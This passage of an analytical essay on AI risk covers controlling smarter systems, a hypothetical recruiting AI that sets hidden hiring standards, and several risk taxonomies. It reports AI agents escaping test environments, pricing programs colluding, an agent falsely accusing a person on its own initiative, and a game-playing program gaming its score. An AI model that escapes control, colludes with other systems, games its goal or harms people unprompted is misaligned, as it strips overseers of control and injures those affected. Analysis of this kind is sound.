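1 / poly(*d*)

where *d* is the polynomial's degree and poly(*d*) is a quantity that grows no faster than some fixed power of *d*. This minimum does not depend on how many bits there are. An ordinary computer can therefore learn a lot by reading the most influential bits. It follows that, for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot get by with exponentially fewer looks at the data.

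PSI also published a version for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof by fixed rules. Lean is far simpler than the system that found the proof, but it can detect a gap in the argument. This was an advantage because Aaronson had written about an attempted proof in 2019 that turned out to be wrong. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, reported in early November that independent review was still under way. It said four researchers who had earlier proved a special case were working through the new proof and preparing a shorter version for other mathematicians.

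The Unique Games proof had a Lean certificate, but a certificate does not make a proof readable. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson and had worked on the conjecture for years, told him that the paper was impossible to read without AI help. She asked OpenAI's model Astra to piece together one of the paper's claims from passages scattered through it. Reading a proof this way gives a kind of understanding, but it depends on another AI system being right.

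Her complaints, which included unclear writing and irrelevant citations, suggest that a machine's result can be opaque because it is badly written up, as well as because the machine is cleverer than its readers. Opacity also depends on how much is already known and how long people have had to study the result. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a mathematician can state exactly what a proof must establish and can take months to read it, since a proof does not act in the meantime.

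### Do the less intelligent ever control the more intelligent?

If Harari's argument about intelligence is right, most of these precautions would be useless in the long run. He told his London audience that there is no example, in history or in evolution, of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one. "Chickens don't control humans," he said, according to The Nerve, and he expects the gap between people and AI to be at least as big.

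A less intelligent thing can sometimes control a more intelligent one. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it can make a dog bite. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who is very worried about AI, gives the example of a baby controlling its mother. But a virus can produce only a few fixed effects, and a baby gets its way because its mother cares about it. Neither case shows how people could control a system that did not care about them.

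Employers are a better counterexample, because they can control people who understand the work better than they do. Hospital managers direct surgeons whose work they could not do, and clients who know no law can dismiss their lawyers. In July 1945, about 70 scientists on the American atomic bomb project signed a petition calling for limits on the bomb's use against Japan. They understood the weapon far better than most of the generals and politicians did, but the army controlled the bombs and dropped two the following month.

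Harari could reply that a surgeon knows more about surgery than her manager but is not more intelligent in the way that a human is more intelligent than a chicken. This is a fair reply, and it means that employers do not refute his prediction about a very large gap. They do show that control depends on more than intelligence. An employer can control an expert because:

- the expert needs the salary;
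- another expert can check the work;
- courts will enforce the contract;
- the expert cannot do much without the employer's building, equipment or money.

Some of these controls can apply to AI. A model does not need a salary, but it needs computers and electricity. Because of this dependence, OpenAI could stop an agent that had found a gap its engineers had missed. A second AI system can check the first, though the two might share faults or learn to cooperate, as pricing programs have. Courts are less useful, because an AI system is hard to punish.

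Another weakness of the comparison with chickens is that people design AI, choose what it learns and test it before release, while chickens did none of this with humans. Harari would answer that AI can learn and change in ways its makers do not foresee, and the escapes of 2026 support him on that point. They also show that people can make mistakes about a system and still recover, provided they notice in time and can stop without serious loss.

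People would have the most trouble checking an AI system's work if the system were far more intelligent than they are. They can rely on a proof they could never have found, because the proof checker Lean can test each step by simple rules, but they have no comparable test for whether a bank's lending policy is fair or a peace treaty is wise. If AI systems became much better than people at such questions, people might not know when to turn a system off, even if they were able to.

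## How this differs from job loss, privacy and misinformation

People who worry about AI often think of lost jobs, lost privacy and false information, which are more familiar harms than machines that act for themselves. One ordinary system can cause all three and also gain a kind of influence that is separate from these harms.

Suppose a hotel chain employs 30 recruiters to sort job applications. It buys an AI system that reads the applications, looks up each applicant online, writes a summary for the hotel manager and picks whom to interview. The chain tells it to find people who will stay for at least two years. Four things then go wrong:

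- Job loss. The chain dismisses 25 of its recruiters.
- Privacy. A security fault lets strangers download the applications, including home addresses and details of illnesses.
- Misinformation. A summary says that an applicant lost her last job for stealing, because the system has confused her with someone of the same name.
- Machine agency. The system finds that people whose careers have no gaps tend to stay longer, so it ranks everyone else lower. Applicants hear about this and take any job they can get rather than spend a year retraining or looking after a parent. Universities offer short contracts to graduates who have not found work, so that their CVs show no gap. Rival hotels see fewer and fewer gaps and begin to treat one as a warning sign. Nobody decided that a working life should have no gaps.

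The system can set this standard while doing its job well. With invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs and 300 of them have a gap. Of those with a gap, 60 per cent would stay for two years, compared with 70 per cent of the others. If the system has nothing else to go on, it will fill every job from the 700 people without gaps, and about 70 of the 100 will stay. Choosing at random would have produced:

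0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 70 = 67

The chain gains three long-serving employees, and 300 people have no chance of a job, although 180 of them would have stayed. If the system learns only from the people it hires, it also cannot detect whether the difference has disappeared.

### Four questions about the recruiting system

| | Job loss | Privacy | Misinformation | Machine agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the harmful outcome? | The chain | Nobody, if it is a fault; a person, if someone steals or sells the data | Nobody, if it is a mistake; a person, if it is a lie | The system, as a means to the chain's goal |
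| Does the harm remain if the system does exactly what it is told? | Yes | Not if it is told to keep the data safe, but its owner can still sell them | Not if it is told to be accurate | Yes |
| What do people lose? | Income and work | Control over who knows what about them | True beliefs, and the applicant's good name | A say in the standards others judge them by |
| What would be enough to fix it? | Other work, or money | Secure storage, deletion and limits on sale | Corrections | Someone who can find the standard, hear objections and change it |

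Suppose the chain's former recruiters find equally good jobs, the applications are secure, and every summary is true. A woman who spent a year nursing her father still gets no interview because of the gap in her CV, and since the gap is real, there is no error to correct.

People have set harmful hiring standards too. Opportunity@Work's *Skilled workers are finally gaining ground* (2026) describes both employers' job requirements and their screening tools as gatekeepers that determine which workers get seen. But when an employer demands a degree for a job that doesn't need one, somebody wrote that requirement and can delete it. At the hotel chain, somebody would first have to discover that the system marks people down for employment gaps. Telling it to ignore gaps might not be enough, since it could get much the same information from the number of jobs on a CV.

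Like the bank's fraud filter, a system that only ranks applications may not be an agent, but from the applicants' point of view it is still an actor.

### Missing jobs, private chats and false answers

The American economy has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth before the pandemic would predict, a shortfall of about 4.5 per cent. This estimate comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US. Irwin and Brown (2026) explain in *1m+ missing jobs* that the report attributes the shortfall to employers not hiring, rather than to layoffs.

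AI may not be the whole cause. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This difference suggests that AI played a part, though some of those industries may also have hired unusually many people during the boom.

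Job loss on a national scale resembles the hotel chain's standard in that no employer chose a shortfall of 1.5 million jobs. But each employer knows it decided not to fill a post, and can usually say why.

People made the decision that threatened users' privacy in the dispute over Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned to auction its platform and users' private chats. The chats came from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Forty-two attorneys general objected. They said the company had promised users never to sell their data, according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never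 sell’ data, AGs say*. A $10 million bid had come from a company formed a day earlier, and the deal put no privacy limits on the buyer, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

The dispute would have been the same even if the chatbots had followed every instruction. A court could protect the users by limiting the sale, without anyone having to work out how the chatbots choose their replies.

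False content is harder to measure, because somebody has to check it. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a test in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A fifth of the answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Companies have since replaced the models, so the figure may have changed.

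People also use AI to deceive on purpose. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies reports of harm involving AI. The most common purpose of the systems in those reports is making deepfake videos, which show people doing or saying things they never did. The tracker counts only reported incidents, so it is a poor measure of how much false content exists.

### Misuse, accident and structure

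Several researchers have tried to classify the risks of AI, and they put machine agency in different places. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, distinguish three kinds of risk:

- Misuse: a person uses AI unethically, for example to make a deepfake that disrupts an election.
- Accident: a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes.
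- Structural risk: AI changes people's circumstances and incentives in ways that lead to harm, even if nobody misuses it and it works as intended.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the railways of 1914. Because the timetables interlocked, a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped turn a crisis into a world war, even though the trains ran as intended. One way to recognise a structural risk is to ask whether the danger would be much the same if any one person had behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

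Incentives can also cause what looks like an accident. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected her early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who might close their unit.

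The hotel chain's standard is a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, at least once other firms have adopted it. If one manager then ignored the rankings, applicants would still avoid gaps because other employers use them. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe also list job losses and the erosion of privacy as possible structural harms, so their category does not separate machine agency from the familiar concerns. It also leaves out some cases of machine agency. "Accident" better describes what happened when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, even if competition contributed.

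The labels can also affect whom people blame. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observes that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX "accidents", whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Anyone who calls the hotel chain's standard structural should add that the chain set the system's goal and could have checked how the system pursued it.

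### Did a human or an AI cause it?

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere maintain a database of AI risks. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,725 risks from 74 published lists. Where the descriptions were clear enough, the researchers recorded whether each risk came from a decision or action by a human or by an AI system. They attributed 42 per cent to AI and 38 per cent to humans. The other 21 per cent (the figures are rounded) came from the two interacting or had no clear cause.

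These figures show how often writers describe an AI system as the one that acts. They do not mean that AI systems cause 42 per cent of the harm, because they count entries in lists. Many of those entries concern things that have not happened, and a risk that appears in ten lists can count ten times.

The hotel chain's standard belongs with the interactions, because the chain chose the goal, the system chose the criterion and other people adapted to it. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks arise this way and that their split is a simplification. The simplification matters because they suggest regulators could use the split to set training requirements for risks caused by humans and technical standards for risks caused by AI. In the hotel chain's case, better-trained managers might still not notice how the system treats gaps, and a system that correctly predicts who will stay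 could pass a technical accuracy test.

The database also sorts risks by kind of harm, using the 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* The table classifies the four concerns under both this scheme and the older one.

| Concern | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | MIT AI Risk Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Structural | Inequality and decline in employment quality |
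| Privacy | Accident if data leak, misuse if someone steals them, structural if AI makes data easier to collect and sell | Compromise of privacy |
| Misinformation | Accident if it is a mistake, misuse if it is a lie | False or misleading information |
| Machine agency | Structural if others adapt to a standard, accident if a system escapes | Split between loss of human agency, AI pursuing its own goals, and multi-agent risks |

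Job loss, privacy and misinformation each have an obvious place in MIT's scheme, while machine agency is spread over at least three categories. One of these, multi-agent risks, includes collusion between pricing programs and appears in only 7 per cent of the published lists. A regulator who worked through the categories one at a time could easily miss that several of them involve machine agency.

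### Harms that grow with agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, start from the system instead of the harm and name four features that make a system more agentic, especially in combination. Three are close to dimensions in Dung's scheme: goal-directedness, long-term planning and directness of impact, which is much like Dung's efficacy. The fourth is underspecification, which means people give the system a goal without saying how to reach it.

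A factory robot can run for months without an operator, but it does only what engineers have specified, so Chan and colleagues call it autonomous but not agentic. The hotel chain's system is highly underspecified, because the chain told it whom to find but not what to look for. Its impact is direct if nobody reviews the rejections. It also has a measurable target, though it may not plan ahead.

Chan and colleagues expect systems with more agency to cause more systemic and delayed harm, in which each decision matters little but the combined effect is hard to repair. They give rent-setting software as an example. They also expect people to lose some of their collective power to govern themselves, either to the systems or to the small group that builds and owns them. They warn of harms nobody has identified yet, because a system may reach its goal in an unexpected way. For example, a program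 playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

This account best describes the hotel chain's standard. A single rejection doesn't change how people plan their lives, but thousands might. Chan and colleagues also draw on the philosopher Seth Lazar, who argues that people with authority must let others know the reasons for their decisions, because consent means little without that knowledge. Lazar is writing about political authority, which a hotel chain doesn't have, but applicants still can't accept or object to a standard they have never heard of.

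### Where the boundaries fail

An AI agent can spread falsehoods on its own initiative. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh accused him of prejudice, and its operator says nobody told it to. If a hotel chain's recruiting agent sent other hotels a false warning about an applicant to fill the chain's own vacancies, this would be both misinformation and machine agency. A correction would help the applicant, but the agent could send another warning the next day, so the chain would also have to stop it from sending messages without approval.

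Job loss can weaken people's bargaining power as well as reduce their income. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, argues that "tighter job markets give workers options". A recruiter who can easily find another job can refuse to apply a rule she thinks is unfair, but if jobs are scarce she may have to apply it. The loss of this bargaining power across a whole economy is part of what researchers mean by gradual disempowerment.

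Sperling would prioritize full employment over cash payments to people who lose their jobs. He wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create work in areas such as caregiving and education. If he is right, money replaces only part of what people lose when they lose a job. New jobs would preserve more of their bargaining power than cash would, though probably not all of it if employers could do without these workers.

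Losing entry-level jobs could also make AI systems harder to understand. If the hotel chain hires no junior recruiters, it may end up with no one who has learned to judge an applicant without the system, just as the welfare office's new officials never learned to judge a claim without a score.

Privacy overlaps with machine agency because people tell chatbots things they might not write in a form. Maryland's attorney general said that children had trusted Character.AI's chatbots with their "innermost thoughts and deepest fears", according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Unlike a diary, a chatbot can reply and ask for more. A buyer of these chats could use them to train more persuasive systems, although in experiments so far, tailoring arguments to individuals has done little to make them more persuasive.

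### Does talk of machine agency distract from present harm?

Critics object that discussing machines as agents draws attention away from the people AI is already harming and the companies responsible. Officials have limited time and money, and studying whether software has goals leaves them less of both for investigating who is buying records of children's chats.

Chan and colleagues respond to the concern about responsibility by separating it from agency. They point out that a court can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They also argue that people who rule out machine agency in advance will not notice when they are giving up their own. These points are arguments rather than evidence, but the paper also cites a survey about fictional robots in which people tended to hold the developers, not the robots, morally responsible. The survey gives some reason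 to doubt that calling a system an agent automatically shifts the blame.

The best evidence on whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from immediate harms comes from Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. In 2025 they published three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

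That is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry. It is less direct evidence about machine agency, which need not involve catastrophe, and it does not show what happens to legislators' time or researchers' budgets. In 2023, AI policy researcher Erich Grunewald looked at some of this, including new policies and funding for groups that work on current harms, and found little sign of distraction. His data were rough and covered a short period. A better test would compare how much time and money regulators spent on privacy or discrimination before and after they took up the risks of autonomous systems.

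The objection also assumes that machine agency is a problem for later. It is weaker in cases like the hotel chain, where the woman who nursed her father is already missing out on interviews, and finding out why requires examining how the system chooses.
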